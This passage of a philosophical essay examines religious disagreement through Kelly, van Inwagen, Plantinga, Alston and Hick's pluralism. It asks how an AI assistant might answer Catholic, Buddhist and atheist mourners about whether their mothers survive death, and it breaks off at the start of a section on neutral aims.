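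The equal weight view says that when two people with the same evidence reasonably hold different credences, both must revise them. Kelly thinks its defenders therefore have to deny that such a case is possible. This commits them to the uniqueness thesis, a version of Feldman's claim that applies to exact credences. Under that thesis, if the right credence is 0.70, someone at 0.69 is wrong. Most people who work on the mathematics of belief think this is far too strict.

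Rejecting uniqueness doesn't by itself help the mourners much. The same evidence may make two nearby credences reasonable, but the Catholic's credence that the soul survives is 0.97 and the atheist's is 0.03, and it is a far bolder claim that the evidence permits both of those.

The idea that the same evidence can permit different credences is also less useful to an assistant than to a person. If the evidence allowed any credence from 0.3 to 0.7, a person's upbringing might determine which one she held, just as an assistant's training might determine its credence. But only the assistant would pass its credence on to millions of people, so it would do better to report the range.

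### Insight that cannot be passed on

Some disputes continue even after both sides understand all the arguments. In *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything*, van Inwagen describes his disagreement with the philosopher David Lewis. Van Inwagen thinks free will is incompatible with determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything that happens later. Lewis rejected this, although he knew every argument van Inwagen could offer and was, in van Inwagen's opinion, a formidable thinker.

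Van Inwagen is still confident that he is right. His best guess is that he has some insight into the question that Lewis lacked and that he can't put into words. He isn't committed to this guess, but he insists that there must be some good explanation of how he can reasonably disagree with Lewis. His reason is that otherwise nobody could reasonably take a side on any contested question in philosophy, or in politics, where well-informed people have long disagreed about whether capital punishment deters crime.

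Van Inwagen then turns this against critics of religion. The Victorian writer W. K. Clifford held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Van Inwagen observes that people quote this principle against believers but hardly ever against Marxists or Freudians. If "evidence" means what one could show to a court or publish in a journal, it doesn't settle most philosophical and political questions either, since opinion about them would be more uniform if it did. If evidence can include private insight, critics can't be sure that no believer has such insight.

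This is a good argument against a double standard. It doesn't show that any religious belief is justified, and van Inwagen says he hasn't tried to show that. The appeal to insight is weaker, because Lewis could have claimed a rival insight just as legitimately. Overcoming Bias's *Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis* complained that Lewis's opponents seem to end up saying "just because, that's why".

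### What steadfastness does for inquiry

Van Inwagen bets that the world would be vastly different if everyone who encountered philosophy refused to take sides. He also gives an example from physics, where some prominent physicists believed superstring theory would come to nothing, while others, including Steven Weinberg and Edward Witten, believed it would guide fundamental physics for a century. If everyone had adopted a view halfway between these two, perhaps nobody would have worked so hard on the theory or its rivals.

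But people can pursue an idea without being confident that it is true. The mathematician with the rejected proof helps her field by continuing to defend it, and she can do so while being less confident that it is correct. The philosopher Gary Gutting distinguishes "decisive assent", which ends the search for reasons, from "interim assent", which takes a side in the dispute but accepts that the discussion has to go on. People who give only interim assent can still make most of the contribution that stubborn people make to inquiry.

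An assistant that drew millions of users towards the same position could damage inquiry, because fewer of them might bother to develop unpopular arguments. This could happen whether the assistant left them all about equally unsure or confidently drew them to its own side.

### Plantinga on arrogance and arbitrariness

Critics of exclusivism often object to it on moral grounds. The historian of religion Wilfred Cantwell Smith thought nobody could decently tell devout, intelligent people of other faiths that they are totally wrong about God. In *The Charge of Moral Arbitrariness*, a part of his book *Warranted Christian Belief*, Plantinga responds to this objection on behalf of a Christian who knows that others disagree and that she can't persuade them.

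He says she can go on believing, believe the opposite, or abstain. If she switches to the opposite belief, she will again hold a view that many people reject and that she can't prove to them. So if holding such a view is arrogant, she is still arrogant after switching.

Plantinga argues that abstaining from a belief is no more modest than holding it. Suppose you think racial discrimination is wrong, and I decline to believe it because some people disagree. I haven't contradicted you, but I have implied that my attitude is the right one and that yours is naive or unfounded, and I can't prove that to you either. He calls this "dissenting", and thinks that if contradicting people is arrogant, so is dissenting from them. I could avoid the charge of arrogance by abstaining without thinking that abstention is better than belief, but then I would have no objection to your belief.

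This reply answers the moral charge. It also matters for assistants, because an assistant that declines to believe in God still disagrees with believers. The reply has less force against conciliationism, because a conciliationist needn't accuse the Catholic of any vice. He says only that she has evidence of error and should take account of it.

Gutting argues that when two peers have opposite intuitions and no argument, someone who sticks with her own intuition prefers it merely because it is hers. Plantinga replies with a story in which the police accuse him of stealing a flag from someone's house. He had a motive and a record of similar thefts, and the mayor claims to have seen him at the back door. But he clearly remembers spending that afternoon hiking alone near Mount Baker, sixty miles away. He can't prove this to the police, but he isn't being egoistic when he goes on believing it,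 because he thinks his memory is a source of knowledge that they don't have.

The Christian believes that she has such a source too, in the Holy Spirit or in a church that the Spirit guides. So she doesn't regard those who disagree as her epistemic peers on this subject, even if they are much cleverer than she is. Plantinga argues that a critic would have to show that Christianity is false before showing that she is no better placed than they are, because if Christianity is true, she probably does have the source.

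The weak point in the comparison is that the police have memories of their own and agree that memory usually works, whereas the Buddhist doesn't agree that the Holy Spirit teaches anyone anything. He may also claim a source of his own in meditation, and Plantinga's defence would serve him as well as it serves the Christian. Plantinga concedes that the charge of arbitrariness may be fair if a believer grants that she has no special source. He also concedes that awareness of other religions can weaken a Christian's confidence enough that she no longer knows what she once knew, although he thinks it can also lead her to reflect and believe more firmly.

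### Alston on relying on an established practice

The philosopher William Alston defended religious belief by comparing religious experience with sense perception. He called ways of forming beliefs, such as trusting one's eyes or memory, "doxastic practices". People learn these practices from others and can't check whether they work without relying on some of them. According to *Religious Experience and Religious Diversity* (1994), a reply to his book *Perceiving God*, Alston thought that Christians who form beliefs from their apparent experience of God are justified partly because their practice is "socially established".

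Other religions have established practices too, and Alston considered this the hardest problem for his position. He asked what we should do if several cultures had different ways of describing the physical world that all worked well, with no neutral way to choose between them. He thought the only rational course would be to "sit tight" with the practice one had mastered, and that by the same reasoning a Christian should continue as a Christian.

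Adams (1994), in *Religious Disagreements and Doxastic Practices*, calls this the best general framework for the theory of knowledge that he has seen. But Turri (2008), in *Practical and Epistemic Justification in Alston's Perceiving God*, rejects Alston's argument that if it is practically rational to engage in a practice, it is rational to suppose the practice reliable, and says Alston's main argument fails without it. *Alston's epistemology of religious belief and the problem of religious diversity* (2001) finds the same sort of mistake and argues that it makes the choice among rational practices arbitrary. The criticism seems right. A Catholic may have good reason to go on praying as she was taught, and a Buddhist has the same kind of reason to go on meditating, but their teachings about the soul can't both be true.

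### Hick's critique

Hick (1997) argues in *The Epistemological Challenge of Religious Pluralism* that none of these philosophers has dealt with the real problem, which is that several religions seem equally well grounded in experience and equally good at making people less selfish.

He thinks Alston's position undermines itself. If religions contradict each other and at most one is true, then religious experience mostly produces false beliefs. Alston must then claim that religious experience is generally unreliable and that Christian experience is the only exception. If Alston had been born to devout Muslims, he would presumably have made the same claim for Islam.

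Alston (1997), in *Response to Hick*, admits that he has no fully satisfactory solution. But he denies that most of the beliefs of one religion contradict most of those of another, and he points out that the contradictions may come more from other sources, such as purported revelations, than from experience. He also says his basic claim was only that if an ultimate reality seems to someone to be a certain way, she has some initial justification for believing that it is so, which other evidence may override. Hick's criticism doesn't refute this claim, but a justification that conflicting evidence overrides can't support much confidence.

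Hick says that Plantinga never comes "within sight of the central issue", because showing that Christians can hold their beliefs without arrogance doesn't settle whether those beliefs are true. Hick thinks people should be suspicious of beliefs they absorbed from their culture. Plantinga had answered that someone who accepts Hick's pluralism probably wouldn't have accepted it if born in medieval France. Hick replies that parents rarely raise children as pluralists, but do raise them as Muslims or Hindus. He has a point that upbringing explains religious belief more often than it explains pluralism, but he grants that an accident of birth doesn't show a belief to be false. Plantinga can also answer that his flag story does address the central issue, because it challenges Hick's assumption that the religions are equally well grounded.

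Van Inwagen had compared religious convictions with political ones, which people hold firmly despite knowing that others were brought up differently. Hick objects that politics doesn't determine anyone's eternal fate. He asks how a loving God could offer salvation only to people born in certain places, and how van Inwagen can be sure that God did not establish Buddhism to save non-Christians if he doesn't know what God has arranged for them. In *A Reply to Professor Hick* (1997), van Inwagen says that the stakes of a belief have no bearing on whether holding it is arrogant. He believes that the Church is God's only ordained instrument of salvation because the Christian faith includes that claim, and he trusts that God's plans for everyone else are just and loving. He adds that Hick's own view contradicts Islam, popular Hinduism and almost everyone else's religion, so Hick is an exclusivist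 too.

That last reply is effective against the charge of arrogance. Van Inwagen's appeal to Christian faith explains his beliefs about the Church but gives people outside it no reason to share them.

George Mavrodes had asked Hick a different question, whether the gods of the various religions are one reality in disguise or human creations. In the first case they would be like a prince who travels among his people as a monk or a stonemason, and in the second like abstract paintings of a landscape. Hick answers that neither comparison fits, because a prince has a plan and painters can see the landscape directly. This dispute is about how to interpret Hick's pluralism, and it doesn't affect the case for holding to a conclusion despite disagreement.

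### What an assistant could use

Kelly's is the argument that applies best to an assistant. An assistant can read arguments about God from many traditions, check whether they are valid, and notice when a popular one depends on a false premise. If it finds a real mistake, Kelly's argument gives it a reason to keep some of its confidence when informed people disagree. It should keep less than a person with a good record would, because nobody has been able to check its past answers about God. Kelly imagines an engineer who builds a weather machine that is right 70% of the time, as often as his peers are. The engineer should give its output the same weight as a peer's opinion, but he can do that only because he has checked its forecasts against the weather.

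Private insight is harder to claim, because neither an assistant nor its users could tell it apart from a bias left by training.

Plantinga's defence depends on a special source of knowledge, and an assistant doesn't seem to have one. It has nothing like the memory of an afternoon near Mount Baker in his example, and no apparent experience of God's presence. If it said that Christianity is true because the Holy Spirit had taught it this, nobody would have reason to believe it. By Plantinga's own concession, it would then be open to the charge of arbitrariness.

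An assistant also cannot "sit tight," as Alston recommends, because it has read many prayers but has no religious practice of its own to stay in. If Adams is right that rationality depends on practices people learn from one another, then an assistant's rationality depends on the practices it has learned, which are mainly reading and arguing and belong to no single religion.

These are equally reasons against an assistant adopting one religion's exclusive claims with a believer's confidence and against it dismissing believers' experience. A person deaf from birth has no reason to conclude that other people only imagine music, and an assistant's lack of religious experience is likewise no evidence that there is nothing to experience. The assistant knows about religious experience from reports, as it knows about almost everything else, and it should give those reports some weight.

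The assistant may still decide that reports of feeling God's presence carry little weight, because they conflict and psychology may explain many of them. Those are public arguments, which the assistant can state and a Catholic user can examine, unlike the claim "I have never felt God's presence."

An assistant can also hold that its credence is right for the evidence it has, while allowing that the Catholic may reasonably have a different one. She has had experiences that the assistant knows only from her description. Even the uniqueness thesis permits this, since it rules out different reasonable credences only for people with the same evidence.

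### A theist assistant and a naturalist assistant

Suppose two companies each build an assistant that follows Kelly's advice. The first assistant concludes that God's having made the universe best explains why it exists and why it is suited to life. Its credence in God would be 0.9 on the arguments alone, but it lowers this to 0.8 because others disagree. The second assistant gives more weight to the amount of suffering in the world and to how closely the mind depends on the brain. It concludes that naturalism, the view that nothing exists beyond the natural world, is true, and its credence in God is 0.1.

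An assistant's credence that someone's mother survived death depends on its credence in God and on how likely survival is if God does or doesn't exist. Suppose both assistants think that the chance of survival is 0.75 if God exists and 0.1 if not. The theist assistant, whose credence in God is 0.8, then has a credence in survival of (0.8 × 0.75) + (0.2 × 0.1), or 0.62. The naturalist assistant, whose credence in God is 0.1, has a credence in survival of (0.1 × 0.75) + (0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.17.

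If its developers allowed it to share its conclusions, the theist assistant would tell the Catholic that her mother probably still exists in some form. It would be less sure about purgatory, and so about whether a Mass would help her mother. Gutting thinks that religious experience provides a good argument for a powerful and caring God, but that no comparable argument supports specifically Christian doctrines. An assistant that agreed would say those doctrines depend on the authority of scripture or the Church, which public argument hasn't established. The theist assistant would tell the Buddhist that something of his mother probably continues, but that it believes in a creator, which Buddhists generally don't. It would tell the atheist that she is probably wrong about God and may well be wrong about her mother, and give its reasons.

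The naturalist assistant would tell the Catholic that her mother has probably ceased to exist and that a Mass is unlikely to benefit her mother, though it may mean a great deal to the people who attend. It would agree with the Buddhist that there is no permanent soul, but doubt that the causes at work in his mother's life continue in another one. It would tell the atheist that she is probably right, although its credence that nothing survives death is 0.83 and hers is 0.95.

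The theist assistant's 0.62 is close to the 0.65 that a conciliationist assistant would reach by averaging the mourners' credences. Someone who heard only the number could hardly tell which method produced it. But the theist assistant could defend its figure with arguments about God, and would change it if those arguments failed.

A mourner who used the other company's product would get a very different answer, so Hick's point about accidents of birth also applies to accidents of training. This gives both companies a reason to suspect their assistant's conclusion, though it doesn't show that either assistant is wrong. They can act on that suspicion more easily than a person can, because nobody can bring the Catholic up again as a Buddhist. A company can train a second model on a different mixture of texts, present the arguments in another order, and see whether the conclusion changes. If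 it does, the steadfast view doesn't justify keeping the conclusion, because it depended on the training mixture or the order of presentation rather than on the arguments.

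## Treating the religions as responses to one reality

Hick thought that accidents of birth should make people doubt that any one religion has the whole truth. After converting at eighteen, he had been sure that Christianity did. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Hick (1922—2012)*, he changed his mind in Birmingham in the late 1960s, where he worked on civil rights with people of other faiths and spent time in their mosques, synagogues, gurdwaras and temples. The languages and scriptures differed, but he came to believe that "essentially the same thing was going on" in all of them, with people opening their minds to a higher reality that made a claim on their lives. His fullest argument for this is in *An Interpretation of Religion* (1989).

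### Hick's argument

The argument starts from the claim that the universe is religiously ambiguous. Hick thinks a reasonable person can see it as God's creation or as nothing more than nature, because there is no compelling proof either way. In an early book he told a story about two people walking along the same road, one of whom believes it leads to a Celestial City while the other believes it leads nowhere. They have the same experiences on the way and will learn who was right only when they turn the last corner. Hick used the story to show that belief in God is a factual claim, even though nothing in this life settles it. The believer can find out after death if she is right, but she can't find out that she is wrong, because in that case nobody survives death.

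He next introduces a principle of critical trust. Like Alston, he thinks people may take religious experiences to be genuine unless they have a reason not to, as everyone does with ordinary experiences. He accepts that drugs and epileptic seizures can cause false religious experiences, but says this doesn't show that all of them are false. He also argues at length that science hasn't ruled out a reality beyond the physical world.

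If a Christian may trust her experience of God, a Hindu or a Muslim may do the same. One religion might still have better results than the others, so Hick compares how far each turns people from self-centredness to what he calls Reality-centredness, which shows in inner peace and compassion for others. He finds saints and some version of the Golden Rule in every major tradition, but he also finds that each has done great harm. As far as he can tell, none does better than the rest overall.

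To explain these facts, Hick (1997), in *The possibility of religious pluralism*, thinks it is simpler to suppose that the major religions are all responses to one ultimate reality, the Real, than that each has its own god. Critical trust rules out treating all religious experience as illusion, and the similar results make it arbitrary to trust only one's own tradition. If each religion did have its own god, Hick asks whether the Holy Trinity would answer prayers in one Birmingham suburb, Edgbaston, and Allah in another, Small Heath.

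### The Real and the doctrines about it

Religions describe this reality in very different ways, and Hick explains the differences with an idea from Immanuel Kant. Kant distinguished things as they are in themselves from things as they appear to us, and held that our minds help to shape the appearances. Hick applies this to religion and adds that culture also helps to shape them. He regards Yahweh, Allah and Vishnu as ways the Real appears to people who think of it as a person, and Brahman and the Dharmakaya, the ultimate reality of some Hindu and Buddhist schools, as ways it appears to people who don't. Hick writes that the Real in itself "cannot be said to be one or many, person or thing". He holds that only purely formal statements apply to it, such as that people can refer to it.

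Kant did not take this step. *The incompatibility problem and religious pluralism beyond Hick* (Ruhmkorff, 2013) points out that he thought human beings have only one way of experiencing the world. He thought different churches could share one true religion, but he saw morality as its core. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religious Pluralism* adds that he expected the separate traditions to fade as people became more enlightened, and that he considered Protestant Christianity the best of them.

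On Hick's account, "God is three persons" is true of the Real as Christians experience it, and "God is one person" is true of the Real as Muslims experience it. The two claims don't contradict each other, just as a tower can look round from far away and square from close up. But we can find out a tower's shape by walking up to it, and Hick thinks nobody can find out what the Real is like in itself.

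Hick also calls religious doctrines mythologically true. A myth in this sense is "not literally true but nevertheless tends to evoke an appropriate dispositional attitude" to the Real. Hick thought that saying Jesus was literally God, without further explanation, made no more sense than saying that a circle drawn on paper is also a square. But the doctrine can still be true as a myth if it helps Christians become less selfish.

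Hick doesn't treat every religious dispute this way. Ruhmkorff explains that on historical questions, and on what he calls applied metaphysical ones, Hick accepts that one side is right and the other wrong, but thinks that being wrong about them doesn't keep anyone from salvation. What happened to a particular woman when she died seems to be such a question. If so, Hick's pluralism doesn't make all three mourners correct, even if we accept it.

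### Whether an indescribable reality can explain anything

The philosopher William Rowe objected that for any pair of contradictory properties, one must apply to the Real. Plantinga's example is that the Real either is or isn't a tricycle, and presumably it isn't. Hick answers that human concepts don't apply to the Real at all. He distinguishes this from the agnostic view that the Real is either personal or impersonal but we don't know which. He cites the Buddha, who said that neither "arises" nor "does not arise" applies to an enlightened person after death.

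Some pairs of opposite terms do fail to apply, as the number seven is neither generous nor mean. But seven is still not generous, and Rowe's objection needs only that. *Personal or Non-Personal Divinity* sharpens the difficulty by taking "personal" to mean self-aware, since it is hard to see how anything could be neither self-aware nor not self-aware. Hick could answer Rowe by retreating to the claim that only negative descriptions apply to the Real, but "not self-aware" might then be one of them, and most Jews, Christians and Muslims would reject that description.

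A reality about which we can say almost nothing also makes a poor explanation. Plantinga and Keith Yandell ask why something beyond good and evil should be the source of moral growth rather than moral decay. Hick needs the Real to explain why religions make people kinder, but he denies that it has any feature that would lead us to expect this. Howard-Snyder (2017) argues that the Real as Hick defines it is impossible, and would have no religious significance even if it were possible.

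Clark (1997), in *Perils of Pluralism*, worries about how accepting Hick's view would affect believers. His children get up early at Easter to look for what the Easter bunny has left, and he expects them to stop soon after a classmate tells them the bunny isn't real. He thinks his son would likewise stop getting up for church if he learned that nobody can know whether ultimate reality is loving or cares about him. Accepting Hick's theory would then weaken the moral change that Hick offers as evidence for it. Clark concludes that even if Hick is right, "he should just keep it to himself".

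This is a psychological prediction, and Clark supports it mainly with what he expects of his own family. He also admits that Hick remained morally admirable. But an assistant that based its answers on Hick's pluralism would introduce it to people who had never asked about it, so its designers would need to know whether Clark is right.

### The charge of exclusivism

The theologian Gavin D'Costa argued that Hick's position "must always logically be a form of exclusivism", because anyone with a test for truth excludes whatever fails it. Hick rejects Aum Shinrikyo, for instance, the group that released sarin gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995.

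Hick replied that by this standard an umpire who calls a foul is an exclusivist, and so is someone who says it is raining. He wanted to reserve "exclusivist" for people who think only their own religion is fully true. He also said his view is a philosophical hypothesis about religions, not a rival creed, and invited people who disagree to find a better explanation. Rose defends him on the same ground.

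D'Costa also asked where Hick gets his test. Hick answers that Christians learn it from Christian teaching, Muslims from Islamic teaching, and so on, and that the Golden Rule sums it up. He says he consults those traditions and not violent cults because he began as a Christian who trusted his own community's experience of God, partly because it produced love, patience and kindness. He then saw similar effects in other traditions and extended the same trust to them. This reasonably explains how he came to his view. It also shows that he had judged kindness to be good before he said anything about the Real, so someone could reject Aum Shinrikyo for the same reason without believing in the Real.

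Hick wins the argument about the word "exclusivism". But he accepts that his theory contradicts part of what each major religion teaches about itself, which van Inwagen also pointed out. He fairly replies that D'Costa does the same to every religion except his own, but calling Hick's theory a hypothesis doesn't remove the contradiction.

### Whether it is a neutral hypothesis

If Hick's pluralism is a hypothesis, we can compare it with others. Clark considers three rivals. In all three, God has a definite nature that people can know something about. In the first, God shows himself as he is, but people see him through cultural filters, some of which distort less than others. In the second, human wickedness corrupts what people know of God. In the third, God has told some people more than others.

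Clark compares the four explanations using Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising confidence in the light of evidence. You multiply your initial confidence in each explanation by how likely that explanation makes the evidence, then scale the results to add up to 1. The evidence here is that sincere, capable people disagree about religion. All four explanations predict this about equally well, so it barely changes your confidence in any of them. A believer who already thinks that God really is loving will therefore start with little confidence in Hick's explanation and still have little after considering the disagreement.

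It would be stronger evidence if the religions were equally good at transforming people. Clark accepts that we wouldn't expect them to be if the other religions came from wickedness or had less information from God. But he doubts that anyone can know that they are equally good at it. We can't see other people's motives, and some religions expect much of the transformation to happen after death.

Suppose we did know that the religions were equally successful. Clark gives no numbers, so all those in the table are invented. The table assumes that equal success is six times as likely on Hick's account, the cultural-filter account and naturalism as on the other two. Clark leaves out naturalism, but equal success also seems likely if naturalism is true, since human practices with similar moral teachings might well have similar effects. One set of starting probabilities might suit a traditional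 Catholic, and the other belongs to someone with no initial preference.

| Explanation | Catholic, before | Catholic, after | No preference, before | No preference, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unknowable Real (Hick) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Cultural filters | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Wickedness | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| God told some people more | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
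| Naturalism | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The Catholic ought to become much less sure that God has told her Church more than others. But most of the confidence she loses goes to the idea that some traditions see God more clearly than others, and only a little to Hick's view. The person with no preference finds three explanations equally likely. Hick would favor his own by appealing to critical trust, which counts against naturalism but doesn't rule out cultural filters. The religions' equal success also gives no reason to think that the Real is unknowable rather than imperfectly known.

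Cramer (2010), in *John Hick's Pluralism*, thinks Hick has also been selective about the evidence. Hick counts the saints in every tradition, but every tradition also has teachings that guide some people to promote violence. Hick knows this, but he uses his moral test to say that religions should drop such teachings, when a hypothesis ought to explain why they are there. The violence makes it harder to treat saints as a sign of contact with the Real without also explaining the persecutors, though it doesn't threaten his claim that the religions are about equal, since he says that each is a mixture of good and evil.

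Cramer proposes instead that the Real has a definite nature and that each religion is true to the extent that it describes that nature correctly. He argues that this lets more people be right than Hick's account does, since Hick holds that nobody's doctrines are literally true of the Real. If Islam is true, for example, Jews and Christians are also right that there is one personal God, and Buddhists are right about much of ethics. Cramer concludes that Hick's view and its religious rivals are all worldviews and should be judged as worldviews.

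Hick describes his hypothesis as the best explanation "from a religious as distinguished from a naturalistic point of view". He never claimed to be neutral between believers and atheists, so an assistant that adopts his view can't claim to be neutral either.

### Beliefs their owners would not recognise

Burley (2024), in *The Metaphysics of Religious Diversity*, objects that Hick misdescribes what believers are doing. A devout Christian who recites the Apostles' Creed thinks that it can change her life because it is true. Becoming less selfish is not her reason for believing it, and she got her idea of an unselfish life from Christian teaching. Burley also finds it condescending to say that every believer is mistaken about ultimate reality and that only the theorist has understood the situation.

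Defenders of this view can answer that religions have changed their beliefs before. Ruhmkorff mentions a comparison with the early Christians, who revised the Jewish idea of one God as they tried to understand who Jesus was. Perhaps learning about other faiths now calls for a revision of similar size. He also thinks a Christian could consistently call Islam true, because belonging to a religion takes commitment as well as belief. It is harder to explain why anyone should choose one religion if all of them work equally well. Hick could reply that religious practices only work for people fully immersed in a tradition.

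Believers are free to reinterpret their religion as one of several responses to the same reality. But when someone asks an assistant what Buddhists or Catholics believe, its job is to describe those beliefs. If it says that both groups express the same truth in different words, it presents a proposed reform as a description, and both groups could object.

The reform may also require more of some believers than of others. Kaźmierczak (2025), in *The Inconsistency and Rhetorical Function of John Hick's Religious Pluralism*, argues that Hick in effect treats the ultimate as impersonal by stressing how unknowable it is. If so, a Catholic who prays to a loving Father has to give up more than a Buddhist whose school never taught that there is a creator.

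### Who is left out

Hick's claims concern the "great" traditions, mainly Christianity, Judaism, Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism, and sometimes others such as Daoism. In *Religious Pluralisms*, Burley (2018) traces this selection to Karl Jaspers's theory of an "axial age", a period in the first millennium BCE when several civilisations supposedly began asking deeper questions. Hick thought the religions that came out of this period offer people a radically better life, while "pre-axial" religions only keep communal life stable. He classed present-day indigenous religions as pre-axial and gave them little attention.

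Hick's moral test also leaves out much of the traditions he does include. To show that Hinduism shares the common ethic, he quotes the *Bhagavad Gita*'s praise of gentleness and compassion. Burley points out that in the same text the god Krishna urges a reluctant prince to fight a war that threatens to tear his society apart. The goddess Chinnamasta, whom Hindu art shows holding her own severed head while blood spurts from her neck, would probably fail the test too. Hick would also remove some doctrines from the major religions, including the idea that people suffer now because of sins in a former life.

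Hick might say that any theory has to start somewhere and that he never claimed to cover everything. That defence is fair for a philosopher's project but poor for a product whose users include people who practise indigenous religions and people who worship Chinnamasta. An assistant that followed Hick would treat their traditions as less serious than their neighbours' without having examined them.

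Hick grants that the naturalist reading of the universe is reasonable, but his theory assumes that it is wrong. An atheist could accept Hick's evidence about saints and the Golden Rule and explain it by what human communities need to get along.

### Theories that keep the differences

Any theory on which several religions are correct must explain how they can be, since they seem to contradict one another. Ruhmkorff calls this the incompatibility problem. He points out that people who think only one religion is correct have a version of the same problem. Catholics and Baptists disagree, yet many Christians think that both have the true religion. They can say this if a denomination needs only true central claims to count as correct, and if the central claims of Catholics and Baptists are compatible.

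This approach works for denominations because they share so much. For the Catholic and the Buddhist, it would mean no longer treating a claim about the soul as central to at least one of their religions. Some believers might accept that, but the mourners are asking about the soul.

The theologian John Cobb thinks different religions may be about different things. He distinguishes three features of reality: the many things that make up the world, the common ground from which they come, and God, who is something like the soul of the world. On this view, a Catholic can be right about God and a Buddhist right about the ground of things, and each is mistaken only in denying what the other has found. This helps less in the mother's case, because the Buddhist teaching that she never had a permanent self is itself a denial. Burley also doubts that the three categories fit, because Cobb groups the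 emptiness taught by Mahayana Buddhists with the Brahman of Advaita Vedanta, a Hindu school, although followers of both traditions have argued hard that the two are different.

S. Mark Heim holds that the religions have different goals and that more than one may be reached. Christians might be saved by Jesus while Buddhists reach nirvana, just as one architect might succeed in making a building that lasts and another in making one that saves energy. Heim takes no position on what makes these outcomes possible, so he isn't committed to every religion's doctrines. Of the theories here, his might appeal most to the Catholic and the Buddhist, since each could hope that a parent had reached the goal that parent lived for. But Heim, a Christian, ranks Christian salvation above the other goals, while saying that Buddhists can rightly rank theirs first. Ruhmkorff suspects that this is incoherent,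 because it is odd to say that your goal is the best and that others are right to think it isn't.

Peter Byrne's theory still posits a single reality but requires much less of what the religions say to be true. The ancient Greeks were talking about water even though they wrongly thought it was an element. Likewise, people of different faiths might all be talking about the same transcendent reality even if most of what they say about it is false. Byrne is agnostic about the doctrines on which they differ, so he could not tell a mourner anything about the soul. Ruhmkorff asks whether a religion that gets hardly anything right except that there is something divine should be called correct.

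Other theories change what it means for a religious claim to be true. Victoria Harrison, drawing on the philosopher Hilary Putnam, says that a claim is true or false only within a system of concepts. "Jesus is the Messiah" could be true in the Christian system and false in the Islamic one, with no further question about which is really right. Christians could still be wrong within their own system, because a claim has to survive ideal inquiry that starts from Christian concepts. But atheism, exclusivism and Harrison's own view each come with a system of concepts too, so each might be true in its own terms, and Harrison could not say that the other two are wrong.

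Paul Knitter, a Catholic who has also taken Buddhist vows, counts religious teachings as true if they promote human and environmental well-being. By that definition, the teaching that the soul survives could be true even if every mind ends at death. A few thinkers go further and hold that reality itself can contain contradictions. An assistant that accepted this view could hardly keep its credences adding up to 1.

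None of these theories makes the Catholic and the Buddhist both right, in the ordinary sense, about whether the mother had a soul. Each either leaves the question open, allows one side to be wrong, or changes what "right" means. Burley prefers not to reconcile the religions. Following the philosopher D. Z. Phillips, he compares philosophers to playwrights who put characters with opposing views on stage without deciding between them. An assistant could do something similar with a multi-view answer.

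### What Hick's pluralism would tell the mourners

"All paths lead to the same place" is a contested claim, but it sounds tactful, and a model that tends to describe religions as compatible may offer it when users disagree. D'Costa and van Inwagen reject it because they think Christianity is uniquely true, Heim because he thinks the paths lead to different places, and atheists because they think there is no such place. Hick himself would not have said "all". An assistant can explain the idea and say whose it is, as it would with any other theory, but it takes a side if it uses the idea to smooth over a disagreement.

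The assistant would also have to decide how much of Hick's view to adopt. His claim about the Real doesn't settle what happens to the dead. If the assistant accepted only that claim, it would tell all three mourners that their question has an answer, that nobody can know it now, and that their mothers' salvation never depended on having the right answer. The atheist might object that this reply assumes there is such a thing as salvation.

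Hick did tentatively propose a view of what happens after death, in *Death and Eternal Life*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as combining Eastern and Western ideas. On this view, a person enters a dreamlike state right after death, shaped by what she expected. Most people need more moral growth, so they then live further lives, each in a new world. Eventually everyone is united with one another and with the ultimate reality, still existing as individuals but without any self-centredness.

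An assistant that accepted this would tell the Catholic that her mother still exists and may have found herself before the throne of judgement, because that is what she expected to see. Her mother would continue to grow after death, as in purgatory, but through several more lives, which the Church does not teach. Having a Mass said could still be good, though the assistant would regard the beliefs behind it as myth.

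The Buddhist would hear that his mother's life continues and that there is no immortal ego, which is close to what he believes. But Hick puts the next life in another world, whereas Buddhists hold that people are typically reborn in this one. Hick thought the popular idea of rebirth tends not to convince people outside the cultures that teach it. He said a more sophisticated version, in which a bundle of karma gives rise to a series of different people, might be true but lacks the moral and practical significance of the popular one.

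The atheist would fare worst, because the assistant would tell her both that her view of the universe is reasonable and that her dead mother is probably having a dreamlike experience much like her life on earth.

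## Setting out the main views and endorsing none

An assistant that gave a multi-view answer would tell the atheist only that some people believe her mother is still having experiences, whereas one that followed Hick would tell her that this is probably true. The multi-view assistant could give the Catholic and the Buddhist the same list of views. All three could check that it had described their own belief correctly, without having to agree about who is right.

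### Terms that nobody has to reject

The best-known argument for this kind of restraint comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who was writing about governments. He used the term "comprehensive doctrine" for a religious or philosophical outlook that covers much of what matters in life, such as Catholicism or secular humanism. He thought that reasonable people in a free society will always hold different doctrines, and that it would be unfair to run the state on any one of them. He argued that they should settle basic political questions on terms that anyone with a reasonable doctrine can accept without giving it up. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) asks whether AI systems could count as persons in Rawls's theory, and explains that his political idea of a person can't depend on contested claims about "the mind or soul".

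A multi-view answer applies the same idea to conversation. A Catholic can accept the sentence "Catholics believe the soul survives death, and most Buddhists deny that there is one" without changing her mind, but she would have to give up a belief to accept "There is no soul."

But a government can fine and imprison people, and most of them can't easily move to another country. An AI company has no such power, and a user who dislikes an answer can close the window. Rawls also limited the restraint to basic political questions. He didn't ask churches, universities or friends to observe it when they discuss the soul, and a conversation with a bereaved woman is more like those discussions than like a court ruling. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, write that the principles behind state neutrality also apply to private developers. They give no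 argument for this, and later list companies' right to free speech among the reasons against neutrality.

Rawls's argument applies directly when a public school or a state hospital provides the assistant. For a consumer product, the reason for neutrality is weaker. The company invites people of every faith to use its assistant and declares no creed, so Catholics and atheists can both fairly expect the assistant not to work against them. A company that sells an openly Catholic assistant has created no such expectation and needn't be neutral. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from research on mediation. It argues that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of people on both sides, and that society needs some assistants everyone trusts but others may take sides.

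### Neutral aims, procedures and effects

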